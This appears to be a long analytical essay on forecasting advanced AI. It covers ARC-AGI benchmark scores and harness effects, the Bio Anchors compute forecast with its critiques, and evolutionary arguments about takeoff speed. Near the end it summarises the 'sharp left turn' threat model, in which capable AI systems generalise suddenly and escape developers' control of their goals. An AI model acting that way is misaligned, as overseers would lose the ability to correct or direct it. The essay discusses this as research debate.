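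OpenAI published GPT-3 a few months after the interviews ended. It has since become clear that the pessimists were wrong about grammar and about whether scale can produce new skills. Cremer had asked her interviewees why nobody could yet automate writing the discussion sections of scientific papers. Six years later, language models drafted most of the RAND review. The questions about causal explanation, planning and acting on the world took longer to test.

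### Chollet's later tests

Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, have replaced their test twice as AI systems caught up. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but used puzzles in which several rules interact. Each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts, and the average test-taker got about 60% right. The best reasoning models at first scored in the low single digits. In that year's competition, which strictly limited computing power, the winning team scored 24.03%, ahead of 1,454 others, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

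The designers switched to simple games for the third version. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions or stated goal, so they must explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan. These abilities overlap with at least three of Cremer's five issues. Two months before the launch, the foundation said in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that the games would require new AI capabilities.

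People with no prior knowledge had solved all 135 environments, but a score of 100% requires more than solving them. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level at launch was

(human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 10 actions and a typical player needed 14, the typical player would score 51%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A model that scores below 100% can therefore play as well as most people.

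When the test launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, about 20 times GPT-5.5's score three months earlier. The blogger Alberto extrapolated from that increase in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and predicted that models would master the test by the end of the year. Opus 5 scored 30.2% later in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

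Software called a harness passes each state of the game to the model and returns the model's move. With the standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises it when the record grows too long. OpenAI had already found in July that these settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. With the standard harness, the model had spent much of its time working out the same game again.

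Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features even with its reasoning effort set to "none", according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That is 34 points above its best result with the standard harness. The runs with memory were also usually cheaper.

Both scores are legitimate, but the 62.7% is the one to compare with other companies' models, since everyone used the same basic setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, wrongly compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The 99.9% is more informative about whether current methods can solve these games, because ordinary products use the same memory features. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that are available to all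 of a company's customers but rejects software built for the benchmark. Such software can hide a lack of general ability. Opus 4.6 once scored 97.1% on a game it had a hand-made harness for, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Astra also wrote a shorthand for the objects in each game, the rules they followed and its planned moves. ARC Prize describes these notes as symbolic world models. They are evidence that, at least for a small game, a language model can produce both the world model that LeCun says it lacks and the symbols that Marcus wants. Marcus could reply that this proves symbols are useful, but he proposed that people build them in.

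ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had said at the launch that mastering the games would not prove a system has this ability. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Few jobs are like that. A new manager, for example, has to learn what colleagues want, and they may change their minds after hearing the first proposal.

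Developers may also have trained their models for this format. Opus 5 was the first leading model that Anthropic developed after the games became public. The Decoder compares its result on them with its result on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on the games, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a puzzle combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. Making the same comparison for Astra would help check its much higher score.

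### What models still lack

The remaining gaps are clearest in longer work with less definite goals. As Naam's figures showed, models fall well short of their benchmark results on real research work at Google and OpenAI. Sarma and colleagues also cite a 2024 comparison on research engineering, in which AI agents beat human experts when time was short but people made better use of extra hours. Agents can now work productively for much longer, so that result may no longer hold. But in both comparisons, the AI was given the task. A scientist also has to choose a question worth asking and notice when a result looks suspicious, and ARC Prize is still working out how to test open-ended innovation.

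AI systems' reliability has not improved as much as their ability to do hard tasks. On the success curve from the earlier example, a system that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks lasting about 20 seconds. That figure extends the curve well beyond where it is trustworthy, but it shows how much shorter tasks may have to be for a system to succeed 99% of the time instead of half the time. Even with a 99% success rate, a firm that processes 1,000 invoices a day would have ten mistakes daily. If a person must check every invoice to find them, the firm saves much less labour than the success rate implies. AAAI's panel wrote in 2025 that most scientists were pessimistic about solving the related problem of false statements soon.

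The inability to learn on the job is the gap that bears most directly on whether current methods will be enough. A model can look things up and keep notes, but in ordinary use its parameters stay fixed after training, so doing a job for six months doesn't change the network as it would change a person. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists continuous learning and a structured memory of past events among the shortcomings AAAI's researchers identified.

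Astra's results show that notes and summaries can be enough for a game, but it is uncertain whether they are enough for a career. A summary leaves things out, and the employee who remembers an odd complaint from March may be the only one who understands a problem in October. Supporters of current methods can answer that longer records and better searches will solve this, or that developers can retrain a model every few weeks on what it has done. If developers eventually let the parameters change continuously, people will argue again about what counts as a new paradigm.

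People are also poor judges of how much these gaps matter in practice. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Models have improved greatly since, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. The programmers' mistake is still a reason to prefer measured output to what staff report, including AI companies' reports about their own research.

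### Which sceptical predictions have failed

In early 2022 LeCun said that language models would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Within about a year, models answered questions like this correctly. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Anyone who took the title literally would have badly underestimated progress over the next four years. ARC Prize, which takes a more moderate position, expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI to learn a game. In September, with its memory features on, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

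Other predictions have held up. Marcus also warned that networks would keep making confident false statements, and they do, though less often. LeCun's doubts about robots remain plausible, since the household robots he describes don't exist. No language model has built Byrnes's billion-dollar company unaided. Chollet's claim that bigger pre-training runs would not be enough also holds, if o3 was something new.

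Some sceptical claims never came with a test. Sarma and colleagues recall the phrase "stochastic parrots", which the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors used for systems that produce fluent language from patterns without understanding it. A system could pass every exam and still fit that description, so exam results can't refute it. The description also gives forecasters no reason to expect that AI will remain unable to do any particular task.

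Sceptics' failed predictions are still weaker evidence for current methods than they look. A claim that AI will never do a task can be proved wrong but never proved right, so a list of such claims will collect failures as long as there is any progress. A sceptic whose predictions have failed repeatedly does deserve less trust about the next one, and *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* goes too far when it says that "the past doesn't predict the future". But a fair test would use claims with deadlines, which can be proved right as well as wrong.

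### What would settle it

Sarma and colleagues would look at models whose training costs $10 billion or more. Both sides expect such models to do better on existing benchmarks, so a more informative test would be how well they handle new kinds of problem, especially ones that involve cause and effect or many steps. If performance on these stays poor despite a huge increase in computing power, the case that a new method is needed becomes much stronger. However, it is hard to design problems that are truly new to a model trained on much of what people have written.

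Cremer proposed that pessimists choose tasks whose solution would change their minds, and that optimists try to solve them with deep learning. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a roughly similar bet at the end of 2024. It lists ten tasks, such as writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000.

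The bet between Marcus and Brundage has a deadline and judges, which make it a much better test than an argument on social media. But some of the tasks come from lists Marcus had already published. Any kind of AI also counts, so a system that combined language models with a completely new method could win the bet for Brundage even though it would support Marcus's view that current methods are not enough.

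A better test would use tasks from people with no stake in the answer. Employers, for instance, could supply jobs that no developer had seen. They would give a model and a newly hired person the same job for three months, with the same access to files and colleagues, and compare how much each improved. Before the test began, both sides of the debate would agree on the budget, the memory features and which changes to the model would still count as current methods.

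Each side would also have to state its odds in advance. Suppose the forecaster thinks that a model has a 60% chance of matching the new employee by the end of 2027 if current methods are enough, and a 10% chance if they aren't. A pass would then raise her 70% to

(0.70 × 0.60) / (0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 0.93

A failure would lower her estimate to 51%, a smaller drop than a sceptic might hope for, because she was never certain of success by that date. If a supporter and a sceptic give the model the same chance of passing, the test can't help settle their dispute, and they should choose another task.

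## What the Bio Anchors forecast got right and wrong

If current methods are enough to build advanced AI, its arrival date depends mainly on how much computing power they need and how soon developers can afford it. Forecasters can extrapolate spending and chip prices from past data. But nobody has built advanced AI, so there is no data on how much computing power it will take, and several forecasters have estimated that number from biology instead. Ajeya Cotra made the most thorough attempt in a 2020 report usually called Bio Anchors. She published her inputs, and six years later forecasters can check many of them separately.

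### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec had published a simpler forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations a second by scaling up from the retina, whose computations scientists understood better than those of any other part of the brain. He then extended a graph of computer speeds, which suggested that supercomputers would be that fast by about 2010, and he expected human-level AI around then.

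Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power before 2010, but human-level AI didn't follow. His estimate was about a hundred times lower than the one Cotra later used, but using hers would have delayed his date by only a few years. His larger mistake was to count only the computing power needed to run a brain, because a neural network takes far more to train than to run. This was an easy mistake to make in 1988, when programmers wrote chess programs by hand and few people expected AI to need an enormous separate training phase.

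### How much computing power training would take

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how many operations it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. She defined TAI roughly as AI that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast.

Her main approach starts from the brain's speed. The brain has up to 10^15 connections between neurons, each of which carries about one signal a second, so a rough estimate is 10^15 operations a second. Cotra multiplied this by ten, on the assumption that engineers' designs would be somewhat less efficient than evolution's. From the proportions of existing networks, she then inferred that a network running at that speed would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Her formula for the training cost is

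training operations = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

Here F is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, P is its number of parameters, and 1,700 × P^0.8 is the number of training examples it needs. H, the horizon, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the network did well on one example. If the task is to guess the next word, the horizon is about a second. If the task is to run a company, it could be years. With a horizon of one hour, the formula gives

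10^16 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^34

The largest training runs of the time used about 10^23 operations, roughly a hundred billion times fewer.

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. So she split this approach into three anchors, with short, medium and long horizons, and added three anchors that use biology differently.

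The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain does while a person grows up and reaches full productivity. At 10^15 operations a second for about 32 years, the total is 10^24 operations. Cotra raised this estimate about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need much more practice than people. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, whereas a professional player trains for a few years.

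For the genome anchor, Cotra treated each of the 750 million bytes in human DNA as a parameter. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains, a much smaller search than one through all possible brains. The horizon is long because natural selection takes about a generation to test a genome.

The evolution anchor adds up the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons appeared. Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^21 animals alive at any time and 10^4 operations a second for each animal, to get 10^41 operations. The rate per animal is for a nematode, a tiny worm. Nematodes are so numerous that, by her estimates, they do about as much computing as all living people.

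| Anchor | Training operations with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^34 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | no estimate | 10% |

The neural network figures use horizons of one second, one hour and one year in the formula, and the genome figure also uses one year. Cotra put a wide range around each number and chose the weights by judgement. She also reduced the probability of any amount that companies could already afford in 2020, reasoning that if so little were enough, somebody would probably have built transformative AI. In the 10% of cases where even evolution's total is too small, she assumed that transformative AI won't arrive this century.

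### From computing power to a date

The report converts these amounts into dates using three trends, which Scott Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, and Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached about 1% of national output. She also expected better algorithms to halve the required computing power every two to three years.

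For example, suppose a company spends $100 billion on one training run in 2040. In 20 years, prices have halved eight times and, at the middle of her range, so have the requirements. In terms of 2020 methods, the run is worth

10^11 × 10^17 × 2^8 × 2^8 ≈ 7 × 10^32 operations

That would be more than enough for the short-horizon anchor but only about a fifteenth of the medium one. The report repeats this calculation for each year and adds up the probability of all the amounts within reach. The result is a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

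Alexander tested the model by changing several inputs at once. He altered the weights, cut maximum spending by 90%, slowed economic growth and the fall in computing prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which made the model look stable, but faster algorithms had offset some of the effect of slower hardware progress and lower spending. Changing one input at a time would have shown more clearly which ones mattered.

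### Yudkowsky's three factors

Eliezer Yudkowsky had watched people make forecasts of this kind since the 1990s, and as a teenager he had made a bad one himself. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, set out his objection as a series of imaginary conversations with Moravec, Cotra's employer Open Philanthropy and others. He argued that the arrival of AGI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
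- how much people know about algorithms and about how thinking works
- how much computing power AGI requires at a given level of knowledge

The date of advanced AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power is required at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate only the first from a trend. Knowledge is much harder to measure, and nobody knows the third. The human brain provides one estimate of the computing power required, but evolution built it by methods quite unlike an engineer's. A forecaster who is badly wrong about any of the three will get the wrong date, however carefully they studied the other two.

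Yudkowsky compared computation with energy. Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He thought they use computation just as differently, and that people find the computational comparison more convincing only because they know less about it.

Yudkowsky also thought that the amount of computation required would keep falling. If researchers in 1960 had had unlimited computing power, their quickest way to AGI might have been to rerun evolution, which he estimated would take around 10^43 operations. By 2020 they knew how to train networks by gradual adjustment, which on Cotra's figures takes about ten billion times fewer operations. He argued that more knowledge should bring the requirement closer to the computation done by a single brain. Companies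 look hard for more efficient methods, and 30 years is long enough to find some. He therefore expected AGI well before 2050, probably through a method to which Cotra's estimates of parameters and training examples would not apply.

Cotra's model already allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computing power needed to train a given system would halve every two or three years, but Yudkowsky thought a steady rate could not represent a new paradigm. If that rate had held since 2006, researchers using only the methods of that year could have matched any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing power. But in 2006 they could barely train a network with more than a few layers on any computer.

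Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report, had chess data that partly answer this. According to Alexander's summary, modern chess software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. By that measure, hardware mattered more. But reaching the 2015 standard of play required better software, because 1995 software could not have done it on any realistic computer. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which level of performance the researcher holds fixed.

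In the essay, Yudkowsky acknowledged a weakness in his argument. If we can't use the brain to estimate how much computing power AGI needs, then we can't use it to show that Cotra's estimate is too high either. He ended up making two separate claims, that her method is uninformative and that, on his own view of AI, her dates are too late. New paradigms can also need more computing power than old ones. Deep learning took far more than Moravec had imagined, which is a large part of why his forecast was too early.

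### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, defended the report on narrower grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that the report had most of the weaknesses critics had pointed out, but still found the method useful because it can limit the range of reasonable dates, even if it can't identify the right one.

Cotra's long-horizon anchor shows how a bound can survive Yudkowsky's objection. She gave an 80% chance that this method, or one needing less computation, would work with 2020 algorithms. If she was right, transformative AI will probably exist by the time developers can afford 10^38 operations. If somebody finds a better method first, AI will come earlier and the bound will still hold.

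Karnofsky also responded to the comparison with watts, saying he would take a forecast based on energy seriously if AI systems improved steadily as they used more of it and had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's energy use. He thought computation roughly met those conditions. He considered a new paradigm quite possible but saw no reason to be confident that one would arrive by 2040, since deep learning had already been the main source of progress for nearly a decade.

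The bound also holds under more pessimistic assumptions about hardware. *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes a conservative version of the model in which computing becomes cheaper more slowly and stops improving after a ten-thousandfold gain. That version still gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

However, a bound of this kind holds only if the compute-intensive method works. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, and that a GPT network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Models have since improved well past that point. Developers also changed how they train models, so this progress isn't a clean test of scale alone, but it makes his suspicion look less likely.

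The bigger drawback is that an upper bound helps little with planning. A prediction that transformative AI will probably arrive by 2052 would be correct whether it arrived in 2028 or 2050. According to Alexander, Cotra also saw reasons why her calculation might be too high and others why it might be too low, and she settled on using it as a central estimate. Readers who took 2052 as her best guess therefore understood her correctly.

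### Six years of data

Nobody can yet say whether the 2052 date was wrong, because transformative AI doesn't exist. When Alexander revisited the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), he judged the date against other people's current forecasts, which mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own forecast to 2040 by 2022. These forecasts are opinions, but the report's inputs can be compared with measurements. Alexander used John Crox's 2025 comparison, which drew on data from Epoch AI.

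| Growth per year | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute, the product of the two | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 follows from the other two expected figures. Cotra predicted fairly accurately how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would become cheaper, which Alexander considers impressive given that she wrote before the data centre boom. Her estimate for computing power was somewhat low because she didn't account for companies running each training job for longer.

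To see how much these differences matter, suppose that effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant yearly rate, that takes

12 / log10(3.6) ≈ 22 years at the expected rate

12 / log10(10.7) ≈ 12 years at the observed rate

Starting from 2020, the forecast's original assumptions give a date of 2042, and correcting both growth in computing power and algorithmic progress gives 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected growth in spending to slow, among other reasons. Most of the difference between the two dates comes from underestimating algorithmic progress. Correcting that alone would shorten the 22 years to 13, whereas correcting only the growth in computing power would shorten them to 18.

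Crox got a similar result from a fuller model. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's calculation to include AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives 2030.

Cotra also deserves credit for predictions outside this comparison. In July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, she described how a company might automate customer service calls. It would train a language model on internet text, refine it on transcripts of real calls, and then use reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI made ChatGPT in much the same way. She also suggested that developers could train models to make complex decisions by stringing together many short steps of reasoning, an idea close to the reasoning models that appeared in 2024. She offered both ideas as ways to avoid long horizons, so they came from her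 thinking about machine learning and owed little to the biological totals.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Alexander quotes Cotra admitting that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She knew of only two papers that tried to measure such progress systematically and relied mainly on one, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI.

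Hernandez and Brown measured how much computing power six later networks needed to recognise objects in photographs as accurately as AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, which means the computing power required halved about every 16 months.

Cotra then adjusted this rate downwards. Researchers had worked directly on that image test, but they couldn't do the same for the efficiency of a transformative system that didn't exist. Such a system might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. Her adjusted rate was about 1.3 times a year, compared with the observed 3.0. Measured in orders of magnitude, roughly a third of that gap came from her adjustment and the other two-thirds from the study itself, so the study's figure would also have been much too slow.

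Cotra's reasoning about image tests was sensible but led her in the wrong direction. Alexander attributes the error to measured progress being slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and fast on hard ones. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task. Companies building the largest language models were working at the limit of what was possible, where many more gains remained.

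Later studies suggest another explanation, because estimates differ widely even for photographs. In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used a statistical model of many image networks to estimate that the required computing power halved every nine months, with a 95% range of 4 to 25 months. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated eight months for language models, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The table shows what each rate would imply for the gap of twelve orders of magnitude if computing power kept growing by a factor of 3.6 a year.

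| Estimate | Time to halve the computing power required | Efficiency gain per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 2 to 3 years | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 17 to 18 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 1.7 times | 15 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 9 months (4 to 25) | 2.5 times (1.4 to 8) | 13 (8 to 17) |
| Ho and colleagues | 8 months (5 to 14) | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) | 12 (9 to 15) |
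| Figure in the 2026 review | 7.6 months | 3.0 times | 12 |

The best current estimate, 3.0 times a year, is much faster than Cotra's assumption, but the evidence doesn't justify that much precision. The slow end of Erdil and Besiroglu's range is about as slow as her assumption.

Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate to measure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues used small models to test many of the improvements made between 2012 and 2023. These tests explained less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a gain of about 22,000 times over that period. Most of the difference that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with computing power. Some algorithmic progress therefore depends on growth in spending,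 so measured efficiency would probably improve more slowly if developers stopped building larger models.

This supports much of Yudkowsky's criticism. He said that nobody could graph knowledge of algorithms the way they could graph computing power, and the largest measured error was in Cotra's attempt to do so. He also correctly predicted the direction of the error. But he predicted it mainly because he thought a new paradigm would replace deep learning, and so far the gains have come from within deep learning. Alexander considers even the reasoning models of 2024 too small a change to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

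Other critics also noticed the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist remarked in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, with two more years of data, expected faster progress and objected that Cotra had used fixed numbers where she should have used wide ranges. A range of 1.3 to 3 times a year for algorithmic progress would have made early dates much more probable. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

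### Did the biological anchors work?

Alexander reports that using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out. He can't decide whether the method worked as Cotra intended or she was lucky.

Cotra's weights explain much of the cancelling. The anchors below the medium-horizon one have a combined weight of 35%, and so do the possibilities above it. The median therefore falls near the middle of the medium-horizon estimate almost regardless of the extreme anchors' values. If she had put evolution's total computation at 10^60 instead of 10^41, the median would hardly have moved. Its stability is evidence that the weights are balanced, but very little evidence about whether evolution's computation is a good basis for forecasting AI.

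The extreme anchors affect the chance of very early or very late dates, and the choice between anchors matters a good deal. The short-horizon and long-horizon figures are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is about 13 years at the growth Cotra expected and seven years at the observed rate. Differences in horizon therefore matter more than Alexander implies when he suggests that they barely matter across twelve orders of magnitude.

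He also argues that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds but haven't transformed the economy. Here he confuses two meanings of "horizon". METR measures the length of task that a finished system can do. Cotra's horizon is the length of experience needed to judge each training example, and she explicitly allowed that a model trained on short examples might learn to handle much longer tasks. A model that is trained to predict one word at a time and can then work on software for hours is the sort of case she had in mind.

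A better test is to compare each anchor with the amount of effective compute available. Starting from 10^23 operations in 2020 and assuming constant growth, developers would reach the anchors in about these years:

| Anchor | At the expected 3.6 times a year | At the observed 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2027 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome and medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
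| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

On these figures, developers have by 2026 reached about 150 times the lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI. That counts against the anchor, though Cotra gave it only 5% weight and allowed that much more compute might be needed. The other anchors remain untested. If growth continues and transformative AI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, the medium-horizon anchor will start to look too low as well. But spending cannot keep multiplying indefinitely, so growth may slow, which would push the later dates back.

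Even a forecaster who drops evolution and the genome still needs an estimate of the brain's speed, because it determines both F and P in the formula. If the brain is ten times faster than Cotra assumed, training requires 10^1.8, or about 63, times as much compute. Joe Carlsmith, whose work for Open Philanthropy she used, considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible. At the growth she expected, a hundredfold error in either direction would have moved her date by about six and a half years, compared with about eight and a half for the mistake about algorithms.

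Cotra's largest error that anyone has been able to measure is in algorithmic progress, but the brain estimate could be wrong by almost as much without the error having shown up yet. It is therefore too early to conclude that the biology was sound and only the deep learning data was flawed. The report's record also doesn't show that forecasters should have ignored biology. In 2020, a forecaster using only deep learning trends could have predicted how fast effective compute would grow, but would have had no obvious way to say how much advanced AI would require. The mistake people can now identify is that the report relied on too little evidence from within deep learning. Comparing several kinds of AI system, and using the disagreement between them to set a range, would have improved the forecast more than adding another biological anchor.

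## Whether human evolution is evidence about AI

Cotra used evolution to estimate how much computing power advanced AI might need. Other forecasters use it to predict how suddenly AI will improve, and whether capable systems will pursue the goals their developers intended. Their arguments start from undisputed facts. Animal abilities grew slowly for hundreds of millions of years, and then human abilities grew very quickly. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Forecasters disagree about what caused these outcomes, and whether the same causes operate when developers train AI.

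### The jump from apes to humans

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, but in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He argued that evolution would have produced modern humans much sooner if enlarging an early hominid's brain had been enough.

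Yudkowsky (2021) uses human evolution to argue against Christiano, who expects AI to transform the economy over several years rather than overnight. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but they have far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it favoured human ancestors who were good at things like chipping hand axes and outwitting one another. Their descendants used much the same brains to build nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky infers that a small change to a mind can make it capable in many unrelated fields at once. If AI developers come across such a change, one system's abilities will give little warning of what the next can do.

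He accepted that AI might develop differently if developers aimed for general ability from the start, and that GPT-3 already covered a wide range of tasks by learning a great many shallow patterns. But he thought developers could find the deeper change, perhaps before shallower systems had time to transform the economy.

Christiano had anticipated the argument in the 2018 essay that Yudkowsky was criticising. For most of their history, he wrote, apes gained little from the abilities that later made humans powerful, because a chimpanzee's survival does not depend on doing science or designing tools. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who barely benefit from passing their knowledge to the next generation, even if the group benefits enormously. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at building on each other's knowledge could therefore have gone unused for millions of years.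 But AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so they should adopt a simple change that makes their systems more useful soon after it becomes possible. Usefulness should therefore rise more steadily.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, illustrated this with an example in the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A student spends years on physics, then needs abstract algebra for a problem in general relativity and learns it very fast. A graph of his algebra would show a sudden leap, while a graph of his physics would show steady progress, because he had been studying physics. Reproduction is like physics in this example, because natural selection had been favouring it, and culture is like algebra, because it came late.

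Yudkowsky called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance because it shows that evolution was selecting for something else but not what curve AI will follow instead. Christiano assumes that progress is smooth unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and Yudkowsky sees no basis for that assumption. Their views are closer than this exchange suggests, since Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

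### Could AI developers miss something simple too?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo thought Christiano's reply needed two assumptions. The first is that apes were a simple change away from accumulating culture, which he gave a 50% chance. The second is that AI researchers will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement, which he gave 30%. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 15%. When a reader asked why he had then moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden takeoff, Ngo answered that each further step into such an abstract argument made him less sure it was about the right thing.

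His doubts about AI researchers have some historical support. The field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. If researchers overlook an idea while computing power grows, they will have far more computing power to apply when they notice the idea, which could make the jump larger. Developers may also select for the wrong thing. They train models on tasks that are easy to score and hope the skills will generalise, so an important ability could go unrewarded for years, as culture did among apes.

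Ngo also described a way for culture to take off suddenly even if selection had favoured it all along. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. Counting the inventor, the number of people who will hold the skill before somebody gets it wrong is on average

1 / (1 − p)

At 90% accuracy a skill lasts through 10 people, at 95% through 20, and at 99% through 100. So as copying steadily improves, the time that knowledge lasts grows faster and faster, much as steady improvement on each step produced a steep rise on the 20-step task. A reader objected that the formula describes only one skill. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so easy skills would start to last before hard ones did, and the number of skills being passed on might still grow gradually. Ngo conceded that this was a good point, though accurate copying probably matters more when some skills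 depend on others.

Little of this can be tested on apes, but people can watch whether AI developers overlook things. Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation, and asked whether they would get there more smoothly than humans did. Shah thought they would, and Ngo leaned slightly the other way.

### Pope's explanation

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares had named the expected jump the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that AI systems would at some point begin to perform very well far outside the areas they were trained in, as humans do and chimpanzees don't, and that developers' methods of controlling the systems' goals would then fail. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope replied that the human jump had a specific cause, which AI training lacks.

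In most animals, he argued, whatever an individual learns dies with it, and only genes carry information forward. Pope estimated how much this wastes. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each individual makes

2 × 20 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^9

adjustments, while natural selection makes one. Then humans began to pass on what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives into the next generation, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this account, individual brains had been improving gradually for a long time. The sudden change was that their learning stopped going to waste.

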